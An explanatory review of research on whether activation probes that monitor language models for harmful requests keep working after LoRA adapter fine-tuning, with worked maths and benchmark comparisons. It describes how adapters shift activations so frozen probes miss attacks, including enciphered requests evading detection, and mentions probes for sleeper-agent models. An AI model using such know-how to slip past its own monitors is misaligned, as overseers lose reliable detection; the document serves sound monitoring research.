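# Low-rank adapter fine-tuning and the survival of internal monitors in language models

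## What are low-rank adapters, activation probes and monitoring circuits?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes how a trained language model behaves by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the intermediate numbers a model computes to score some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers use probes to monitor models that they also keep customising with adapters. An adapter changes the numbers that a probe uses, so a probe that worked before an adapter update may fail after it.

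Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often that happens. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, claims to have run the first systematic test across routine kinds of update. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the largest commercial systems.

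### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks mostly multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers set during training. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

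A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it:

new vector = old vector + block(old vector)

This running sum is the residual stream. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the residual stream at one token and one layer is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a change in what one layer adds also reaches every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

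### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the result is a new model as large as the old one. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that meant storing about 350 gigabytes for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. They froze each original weight matrix W and trained only a correction to it, which they forced to be the product of two thin matrices:

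W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r to be much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. For an input vector x, A compresses x into r numbers, B expands those into d numbers, and the model adds the scaled result to Wx. The correction to one matrix can therefore change that matrix's output in at most r independent directions, whatever the training data, but the rank does not limit the size of the change.

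A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288. They adapted only the weight matrices in the attention blocks. With rank 4 on two of those matrices per layer, the file for one GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

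Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially computes exactly what the base model does. Any later difference between their activations on the same text comes from the training.

At deployment, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. The model then runs at its original speed, and subtracting the adapter's matrix product from W′ restores W. The developer can instead keep W and the adapter separate and add their outputs at run time, which allows one copy of the base model to serve many customers with different adapters. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The merged and unmerged versions compute the same function up to rounding, so in principle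 merging should make no difference to a probe.

Full fine-tuning differs from LoRA in what it permits. Its change to a matrix can have any rank, and it usually touches parts of the model that an adapter leaves frozen. The difference is one of degree, since an adapter on every matrix at full rank can express roughly what full fine-tuning can. A common variant, QLoRA, trains the adapter on top of a base model stored at reduced numerical precision. (Readers who go back to the 2021 paper will find "adapter" used there for an older method that inserts extra layers. Most people now use the word for LoRA modules too.)

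### Activation probes

A linear probe computes one number from one activation vector h:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 parameters. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this formula and pass the score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can be read as a probability of harm.

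To fit a probe, a developer collects prompts with known labels, runs them through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to match the scores to the labels as closely as possible, usually by logistic regression. The language model itself does not change. A small dataset can be enough. Duan used at most 1,000 examples per monitor, half of them positive where possible, and set aside 30% for testing. In earlier work, Anthropic fitted linear probes on the residual stream to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in hidden ways. It used small generic datasets that contained no specific information about the misbehaviour.

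A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation vector, and probes differ in which vectors they use. Duan's probe uses only the vector at the last token of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues score the exchange at every token while the model is still writing. During training, they average the scores over a sliding window so that one odd token cannot cause a whole reply to be flagged. Both methods add very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

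### From scores to alarms

The developer picks a threshold, and the system raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.4, and five harmless prompts the scores 1.5, 0.2, −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones, so its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.7 removes the false positive but misses one more harmful prompt, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%. The pair of rates at a given threshold is called an operating point.

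The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the ranking without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and random guessing gives 0.5.

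For a deployed monitor, the false-positive rate tends to matter most because almost all traffic is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. A threshold chosen this way depends on the scores that one model and one probe produced on that data.

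### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The best probes were more elaborate than w·h + b. They applied a small neural network to each token's activation and then picked out the most suspicious stretch of text. A plain linear probe averaged over all tokens, trained only on short prompts, missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The language model was the same in both tests, so a probe can fail badly without any adapter. A fair test of an adapter therefore has to score the same inputs before and after the adapter is added.

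Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that first screens all traffic with a linear probe. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. Because a first-stage alarm leads to this second check rather than a refusal, the developers can set the first probe's threshold low. When they ran the complete system on production traffic in shadow mode, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. According to Anthropic, the system requires about 1% more computation.

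OpenAI followed in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" on two models, Sol and Terra. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards for the successor model build on these improvements.

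A company that owns both the model and the probe can refit the probe after every update, if it notices the need and has the labels. LoRA makes a riskier arrangement easy, in which one base model and one probe fitted to it are used with a growing collection of adapters that the probe's makers may never have tested. This arrangement assumes that the representation the probe reads will stay stable while the model around it changes, an assumption Duan calls an "implicit contract".

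### Circuits, and why a probe is not one

In interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, a circuit is a group of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. One small, well-known circuit lets a model continue a phrase that it has already seen. An attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector. A head in a later layer uses those records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off a head, or swapping in its output from a different text, and checking whether the behaviour breaks in the way the explanation predicts.

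Fitting a probe involves no such intervention. A high AUROC shows that information about harmfulness, for example, is available at the layer the probe reads, but not which components put it there or whether the model uses it.

A probe at layer 16 might detect harmful requests. Components in the first sixteen layers identify a request as harmful from its words and their context, and components in later layers may turn that into a refusal. An adapter on the later layers could stop the model from refusing without changing the probe's input, so the probe would still work. An adapter on earlier layers could leave the detecting components intact but shift the activations so that w no longer lines up with their output. The probe would then fail although the model still recognises harmful requests. A probe's score is therefore weak evidence about the state of the circuit, whether the probe works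 or fails.

A monitoring circuit consists of the components that compute the monitored signal and whatever reads that signal. The signal is the information that separates the cases a probe should tell apart. Most available measurements concern the part that reads the signal. Duan describes the benchmark as "behavioral, not mechanistic" and does not try to explain which internal directions move.

### Four senses in which a monitor can survive

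The claim that an adapted model's monitor survived can mean at least four different things, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it did.

The weakest form of survival is that the signal is still present, meaning some readout of the new activations can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The usual test is a refit probe, which is trained with labels on the updated model. If it succeeds where the old probe fails, the signal has drifted, so the model now encodes it differently. The signal has been erased if no readout can recover it. Erasure is much harder to establish, because a failed linear refit rules out only linear readouts.

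A developer who has already deployed a probe also needs the frozen probe, with its old w and b, to keep ranking harmful cases above harmless ones in the new activations. Comparing AUROC before and after the update measures this directly. Duan counts a loss of 0.05 or more as a "big drop" and treats any probe that ends below 0.70 as unusable. Developers need limits like these to decide whether a probe is stale. If the frozen probe still ranks the test cases well, that also shows that the information it reads is still present in the activations for those cases.

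The threshold can stop giving the intended alarm rate even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose an adapter raises every score in the nine-prompt example by 1.0. The order of the prompts does not change, so the AUROC stays at 0.85. But at the old threshold of 0.5, the alarm now flags all four harmful prompts and two of the five harmless ones, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. A downward shift would reduce alarms and let attacks through. A steady false-positive rate does not guarantee that the alarm still catches attacks, because the scores of harmful prompts can fall while those of harmless prompts stay the same.

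The last sense is coverage, or whether the signal still includes the behaviour that people worry about. Suppose a probe is fitted to detect harmful requests in plain English, and an adapter later teaches the model to answer requests written in a cipher. On the old test prompts, the probe's scores and AUROC may stay the same, the threshold may still give 1% false alarms, and a refit on the old labels may work. The probe may still miss every enciphered request, and no test on the old prompts would reveal it.

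## How does an adapter change the activations that a probe reads?

An adapter adds a vector to the output of every weight matrix it modifies, and these additions also alter what later layers compute. The activations that a probe reads include the combined effect of all these changes up to its layer.

### One input through one adapted matrix

For an input vector x, Hu and colleagues give the output of an adapted matrix as

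Wx + (α/r)BAx

Call the rows of A a₁ to a_r and the columns of B b₁ to b_r. The adapter's part is then

(α/r)[(a₁·x)b₁ + … + (a_r·x)b_r]

Each row of A measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and the adapter adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that measurement. At rank 1 there is only one such measurement per matrix and token, the projection of the input onto A. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trains a rank-1 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and can therefore record everything the adapter does at a given matrix as one number for each token.

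How the addition reaches the residual stream depends on which matrix the adapter modifies. The last matrix in an attention or feed-forward block writes to the stream, so a vector added there enters it directly. Some other matrices in the attention block determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens. An adapter on those affects the stream indirectly, by changing the mixture of information that the block passes on.

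### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the activation at some token is h = (2, 1, 0). The probe reads the second coordinate, so w = (0, 1, 0), b = 0 and the score is 1.

Now add a rank-1 adapter that takes half of the first coordinate and writes it into the second. Here A is the row (1, 0, 0), B is the column (0, ½, 0), and the scale α/r is 1. The new activation is

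(2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, ½, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

and the score rises from 1 to 2. If B is (0, 0, ½) instead, the adapter writes into the third coordinate. The activation becomes (2, 1, 1) and the score stays at 1.

Suppose, however, that a later layer adds the third coordinate to the second. In the base model the third coordinate is 0, so this layer leaves (2, 1, 0) unchanged. In the adapted model the same layer, with the same weights, turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 1), and a probe placed after it gives a score of 2. An adapter designed to avoid the probe's direction therefore may not succeed just by keeping its own writes out of that direction.

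Whether the adapter harms the monitor depends on how it changes the scores of other prompts. If every prompt has a first coordinate of 2, the adapter that writes into the second coordinate raises every score by 1 and leaves their ranking unchanged. But suppose that (2, 1, 0) comes from a harmful prompt and (6, 0, 0) from a harmless one. The same adapter raises the harmful score from 1 to 2 and the harmless score from 0 to 3, reversing their order, because the probe's score now also depends on the first coordinate.

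### How the change builds up through the layers

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact account of how the changes combine. Let h be the activations entering a layer in the base model, and E the difference between the adapted model's activations and the base model's at that point. Let F be the original layer, including the step that adds its result to the stream, and F′ the adapted layer. The difference leaving the layer is

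E_next = [F′(h) − F(h)] + [F′(h + E) − F′(h)]

The left bracket is the effect of applying this layer's own adapter to the old input, and the right bracket is the layer's response to changes from earlier layers. If a layer has no adapter, the left bracket is zero, but the right one is usually nonzero.

For a frozen linear probe at any layer, the effect on the score follows directly:

new score = old score + w·E

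This relation is exact, however large E is. Wu proves the same relation for the model's frozen output layer, where the lead of one candidate token over another changes by the projection of E onto a fixed direction. A probe is also a fixed linear readout, so only the part of E along w can affect its score. The probe's ranking of a harmful and a harmless prompt changes only if w·E differs between the two.

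Wu also measured how large E becomes, using a model with 48 layers and 125 billion parameters, about 6 billion of which are active for any one token. The model is much larger than most in this literature. Wu trained rank-16 adapters on seven tasks in succession. Each task was to inflect words in a different language, such as Navajo or Amharic. After each task, Wu ran the same maths and code problems through the model. The adapters had not been trained on these problems.

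After one task, the activations entering the output layer had moved by about 45% of their original length on maths and 25% on code. After seven tasks, they had moved by 97% and 39% with one continually trained adapter, and by 64% and 35% with a fresh adapter trained for each task and merged before the next. For the continually trained adapter on maths, the drift rose from 13% after the first layer to 57% after layer 24 and 139% after layer 36, then fell to about 100% at the end.

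Those layers all had adapters, so the figures combine the changes each layer created with the changes it passed on. Another of Wu's experiments separated the two by freezing every layer and training only a lookup table that feeds into the second layer. On maths, the drift was zero after layer 1, but the frozen layers then increased it from 4% after layer 12 to 9% after layer 24 and 36% after layer 48.

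All of these results come from a single training seed. Activations can drift without the model getting worse. The model whose maths activations moved by 97% predicted the reference maths solutions better than the base model did.

### Why low rank does not keep the change small or simple

Wu shows why an adapter's rank does not limit the size of its effect. Any update to a matrix splits into components, each with a strength σ and an input direction v. For a single input x, the squared size of the change is

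σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

An adapter's rank sets the number of terms in its update, not how far the update moves the output. A rank-1 update of strength 10 moves the output by 30 units if the input has a component of 3 along the update's input direction v. Even a rank-64 update leaves the output unchanged if the input has no component along any of its 64 input directions.

The change also does not stay low-rank in the residual stream. A rank-4 adapter on the attention output matrices of forty layers can write in up to 160 directions, and a rank-32 adapter in up to 1,280. The blocks' nonlinearity can add further directions. For example, if a function replaces negative numbers with zero and its input moves along a straight line from (0, −1) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), its output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), so a change along one direction becomes a change in two.

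### Is LoRA gentler than full fine-tuning?

LoRA has a reputation as gentler than full fine-tuning, and it often does change the weights less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning experiment in which LoRA's total change to the weights was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. LoRA also left the embedding and output layers identical to the base model's.

The structure of the change is less reassuring, because LoRA can give a weight matrix strong components that resemble none of its original ones. A singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a ranked list of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, called a singular vector, with a certain strength. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these lists before and after training in LLaMA2-7B and the smaller RoBERTa-base. After full fine-tuning,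 the strongest singular vectors still closely matched original ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest were "intruder dimensions", meaning that their cosine similarity with every original singular vector fell below a chosen threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) LLaMA2-7B had intruder dimensions with adapters of ranks up to 256, but had none with a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths.

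*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) offers an explanation for intruders, which are directions in the fine-tuning update strong enough to stand out from the original weight matrix. Full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and none of them was strong enough to stand out. LoRA puts comparable energy into at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank. Even so, LoRA does not always produce intruders. With the same training recipe at rank 256, the share of weight matrices containing an intruder ranged from 0% in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Mistral-7B. Halving the learning rate lowered Mistral's share to 27%.

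Intruders affect how much the model forgets. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 maths adapter on LLaMA2-7B and shrank the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Maths accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the increase in loss that fine-tuning had caused on pretraining text fell by a third. In RoBERTa, shrinking original components of similar strength made forgetting worse. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also lost earlier tasks faster, especially at the lowest ranks, when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter before training the next.

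The total size of an update therefore predicts its effects poorly. Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of a Mistral adapter only in the matrices where their theory predicted intruders. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340. A change of the same total size in the other matrices raised it to 39.

There is little evidence on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning changes activations more, which is the comparison that matters for a probe. The direct comparisons come from image models, and their results conflict. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning shifted deep-layer features more than LoRA did. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that LoRA caused more drift in every block. Its first analysis gave the opposite result, an error later traced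 to mismatched ranks and sample sizes. Its full fine-tuning recipe also deliberately kept the lower layers close to their starting point, so the outcome depends on the recipe as much as on the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026), LoRA changed which layers drifted and how, but did not prevent drift.

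The two studies that disagree measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the activations within each of two sets are arranged relative to one another. Rotating all the activations together can change a frozen probe's scores without changing CKA. In Wu's experiment, the model with the lowest CKA on maths (0.13) had drifted less than one with a CKA of 0.37. Resolving the disagreement over CKA would therefore not establish which method disrupts a frozen probe less.

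### What sparse autoencoders find in the adapter's contribution

Other work uses sparse autoencoders to try to describe what the adapter adds. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and heavy use of features, in the hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise.

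In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. To isolate the adapter's contribution, the study ran the same text through the base and adapted models and took the difference between their activations at six layers. It then trained 24 sparse autoencoders on these differences, one for each combination of rank and layer. The study compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the base model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features.

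The paper equates the difference with BAx, the output of a single adapter module. That holds only at the first matrix the adapter changes. At layer 38 the difference is the E of the equations above, with everything the earlier layers have created and passed on. The subtraction is still a sound way to measure E. These are the results at layer 38:

| Rank | Mean length of the difference | Mean principal angle | Active features per token | Error of base dictionary | Error of adapter dictionary |
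|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 321 | 74.6° | 30.3 | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 345 | 74.7° | 33.7 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 321 | 74.2° | 35.0 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 331 | 74.4° | 41.7 | 1.22 | 0.65 |

Raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 32 hardly changed the length of the difference between the adapted and base activations. It did increase the number of features active on each token, and in the middle of the network it made the differences less similar in structure to the base activations. At layer 22, the CKA between the differences and the base activations fell from 0.19 to 0.09.

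Principal angles measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The angles range from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for perpendicular ones. Prasanth K compared the 256 leading directions of each adapter dictionary with those of the base dictionary and found an average angle of about 74° at every rank and layer. Prasanth K takes this as evidence that adapters work in a subspace separate from the base model's features.

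Interpreting the measured angles requires comparing them with chance. In the 3,584-dimensional activation space, two unrelated 256-dimensional subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 256/3,584, or 1/14, which corresponds to average angles of roughly 75° to 77°. The measured angles are about the same, perhaps slightly smaller.

The same problem affects the paper's other comparison, which looks for the best match to each adapter feature among the 16,384 base features. The average best cosine similarity was 0.071, and the paper compares this with an expected value of about zero for random vectors. That value is right for a single random pair, but the best of 16,384 random pairs would be around 0.067. The two dictionaries therefore look unrelated, but this doesn't establish that the adapter has moved activations in new directions. Features that hardly ever activate during training could stay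 near their random starting directions and produce similar numbers. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two dictionaries trained independently on the base model, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

The base dictionary reconstructed the differences less accurately than a dictionary that always returned zero, which would have a relative error of exactly 1. The base dictionary's error was above 1 at every rank and layer, and between 2.1 and 2.5 at layer 5. The adapter dictionaries had errors 46% to 86% lower on text held back from training, so the differences have a structure that a dictionary can learn.

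But Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, while the test gave it differences between activations. A sparse autoencoder can use a feature only in positive amounts. If an adapter weakened a familiar feature, the difference would contain a negative amount of it, which the base dictionary could not represent. A fairer test would compare how well the base dictionary reconstructs full activations from the adapted model and from the base model. The adapted model's full activations stayed close to the base model's, with a CKA above 0.93 throughout.

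Prasanth K concludes that there is a "monitoring gap", in which tools built on the base model may miss what an adapter encodes. The worry is reasonable for audits that rely on a base-model dictionary, but the evidence is preliminary. The study used one dataset and one seed. It also could not link the new features to any behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

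A linear probe has no dictionary and computes w·h on the whole activation, so anything the adapter adds along w changes the score. Even an addition nearly perpendicular to w can matter if it is long. In 3,584 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with any given vector, so a difference of length 330 in such a direction would move the score of a probe with unit-length w by about 5.5. That shift might be negligible or make the probe unusable, depending on how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie along w and on whether both groups move together.

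None of these studies fitted a probe for harmfulness or measured w·E for one, so they cannot say which case is typical.

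## Does a frozen probe still tell the cases apart after adapter tuning?

A frozen probe often still tells the cases apart after adapter tuning, but not reliably. In the largest available test, Duan's benchmark of June 2026, a little under half of the frozen probes lost a substantial part of their ranking ability after adapter tuning, and about one in seven became unusable. The benchmark compares adapters with quantisation, another routine change to a deployed model. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

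### How the benchmark works

Duan fitted probes for four properties in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One probe detects harmful requests and another detects personal information. A third, called refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The fourth detects high-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts built from matched templates.

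Each model then went through up to twelve kinds of update:

- Five were forms of quantisation. INT8 uses 8 bits per weight and NF4 uses 4. GPTQ and AWQ are other ways of compressing the weights, and W8A8 compresses the activations too.
- Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for refusing unsafe requests, and for rewriting text to remove personal information.
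- Three were the same adapters merged into the weights.
- One was a QLoRA adapter, trained for safety on an NF4 base.

Duan read activations at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training examples, and froze them. Duan then ran the same held-out prompts through the original and updated models and compared the probes' AUROCs.

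Each such comparison is a cell, such as the third harmfulness probe at layer 12 of Qwen, tested after the privacy adapter. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which Duan completed 2,520. The missing 360 are all on Gemma, which lacked public checkpoints in the GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 formats.

Duan fixed three criteria before the full run. Duan counts a cell only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update, and every completed cell met this condition. A loss of 0.05 or more is again a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update is an operational failure. Since every probe started at 0.75 or higher, every operational failure is also a big drop. But a probe can have a big drop without failing operationally. For example, one that falls from 0.99 to 0.93 still ranks most pairs correctly.

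### Results by type of update

| Update | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in AUROC | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantisation | 1.46% | 0% | −0.0021 | 480 |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantisation | 3.33% | 0% | −0.0059 | 240 |
| W8A8 quantisation | 0.83% | 0% | −0.0062 | 120 |
| LoRA | 43.33% | 13.75% | −0.0374 | 720 |
| Merged LoRA | 43.19% | 13.75% | −0.0381 | 720 |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% | −0.0571 | 240 |

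Quantisation had almost no effect on the probes, causing 16 big drops and no failures in 840 cells. LoRA was far more damaging, though its effects varied widely. Of the 720 LoRA cells, 408 had no big drop, 213 had a big drop but kept an AUROC of at least 0.70, and 99 failed.

The median loss across the LoRA cells was 0.0374, but more than a third of the cells lost at least 0.07. Duan attributes the heavy losses to particular combinations of monitor and layer.

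The contrast with quantisation doesn't depend on setting the limit at 0.05. When Duan moved the limit anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the big-drop rate stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every adapter family. The contrast also holds without the synthetic high-stakes prompts, with rates of 2.5% for quantisation and 47.6% for LoRA.

The exact percentages are less certain to carry over to new adapters. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for LoRA's big-drop rate, but the calculation treats the 720 cells as independent, even though they come from only six trained adapters, three on each model, and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. The QLoRA figures come from only two adapters. A different set of adapters could easily give a rate outside the reported intervals.

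### What the controls rule out

Duan tested each LoRA adapter both merged and unmerged, and the results barely differed. The median difference between matched cells was 0.0000, though two cells had a big drop only with the run-time adapter and one had a big drop only with the merged adapter. If the extra run-time computation or the rounding in merging were disturbing the probes, the two versions would have given different results. The damage therefore comes from the change to the weights, not from how the developer serves the adapter, and merging does not fix it. Because the merged cells nearly duplicate the LoRA cells, they add little evidence about how common failures are.

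Duan also trained the safety adapter with three different seeds to test whether a single unlucky run had produced an unusually destructive adapter. The median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between seeds. That makes an unlucky run an unlikely explanation, although 0.024 is not negligible beside a typical loss of 0.037. The test covered only one task and one recipe, so it doesn't show how much adapters trained on other data would differ.

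The main probes all read the last token of the prompt, so Duan also checked whether the losses were specific to that position. In a smaller test of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 on average, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, so moving the probe to the response would not have avoided the problem.

### Why QLoRA does worse than quantisation alone

The damage from QLoRA does not resemble that from quantisation, even though QLoRA starts from a quantised model. Duan attributes this to the different aims of the two procedures. Engineers design quantisation to keep a model's outputs as close as possible to the original, which seems to leave the activations that a probe reads nearly unchanged. Adapter training is meant to change the outputs, and nothing in it protects the direction that a frozen probe uses. Even a low-rank update can rotate the activations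 enough to make the probe misclassify them. On this account, the adapter causes the damage by moving the representation, and the NF4 base alone is harmless. The benchmark did not test this interpretation.

Duan also suggests, on weaker evidence, that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with adaptation. QLoRA had more big drops than LoRA (53.75% against 43.33%), but the QLoRA figure covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA figure pools safety, privacy and general adapters. The gap might therefore reflect the task rather than the quantised base.

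Bakker and Louizos (2026) provide a better-matched comparison in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They mainly study a different kind of probe, but tested ordinary linear probes as a baseline. They trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same refusal task with the same settings, and also tested quantisation without an adapter. The figures below are mean changes in AUROC for the ordinary probes, in points of 0.01.

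| Model | NF4 alone | LoRA, 256 examples | QLoRA, 256 examples | LoRA, 512 examples | QLoRA, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.6 | −9.7 | −9.3 | −8.0 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | −8.1 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −5.8 |

QLoRA did more damage than LoRA with 512 examples and less with 256. The only difference that is large relative to the standard errors is for the 7B model at 256 examples, where LoRA did more damage. With quantisation alone, the 3B model lost 3.6 points, mostly at one layer, but with QLoRA it lost on average only about 0.7 points more than with LoRA, which is small relative to the standard errors. So the adapter accounts for most of QLoRA's damage, and it is uncertain whether the quantised base adds any.

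### Why the studies disagree about the size of the loss

Bakker and Louizos found that LoRA adapters lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.051 to 0.097 on average, a larger loss than Duan's medians. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained nine LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, using three datasets and three lengths of training. Their median loss was about 0.009, roughly a quarter of Duan's LoRA median.

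Shire and Kim averaged results over five probes for each of nine adapters and found that none of the adapters made the probe stale by Duan's criteria. The worst adapter came close, with an average fall of 0.047 and a fall of 0.055 on one probe. Its training conversations contained some of the evaluation prompts, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Adapter rank cannot explain the gap, because all three studies used rank 16. Shire and Kim also used the same learning rate and scaling as Bakker and Louizos. Their training lengths overlap too, since Shire and Kim's shortest runs used about 400 examples and Bakker and Louizos used 256 and 512. But the studies differ in models, monitoring datasets and fine-tuning tasks, and Shire and Kim's median also includes runs of up to 6,400 examples. Shire and Kim call the difference "unexplained" because their data cannot separate the effects of model,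 data, task and training length.

The probes also differ, which may matter as much. Shire and Kim fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over tokens, and chose the layer and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large probe weights) that worked best before the update. Bakker and Louizos fitted theirs on 315 prompts, read only the last token, and averaged the results over the same six layers as Duan, so their average includes layers that a developer might never choose. Shire and Kim found some support for this explanation in released model updates, such as a base model's instruction-tuned successor. At the chosen layer, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106, and by 0.157 with weaker regularisation. They did not run the comparison needed to determine how much of the gap for adapters comes from the choice of layer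 and probe.

The results are also harder to compare because Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos report means. A few very bad layers can greatly lower a mean but hardly affect a median.

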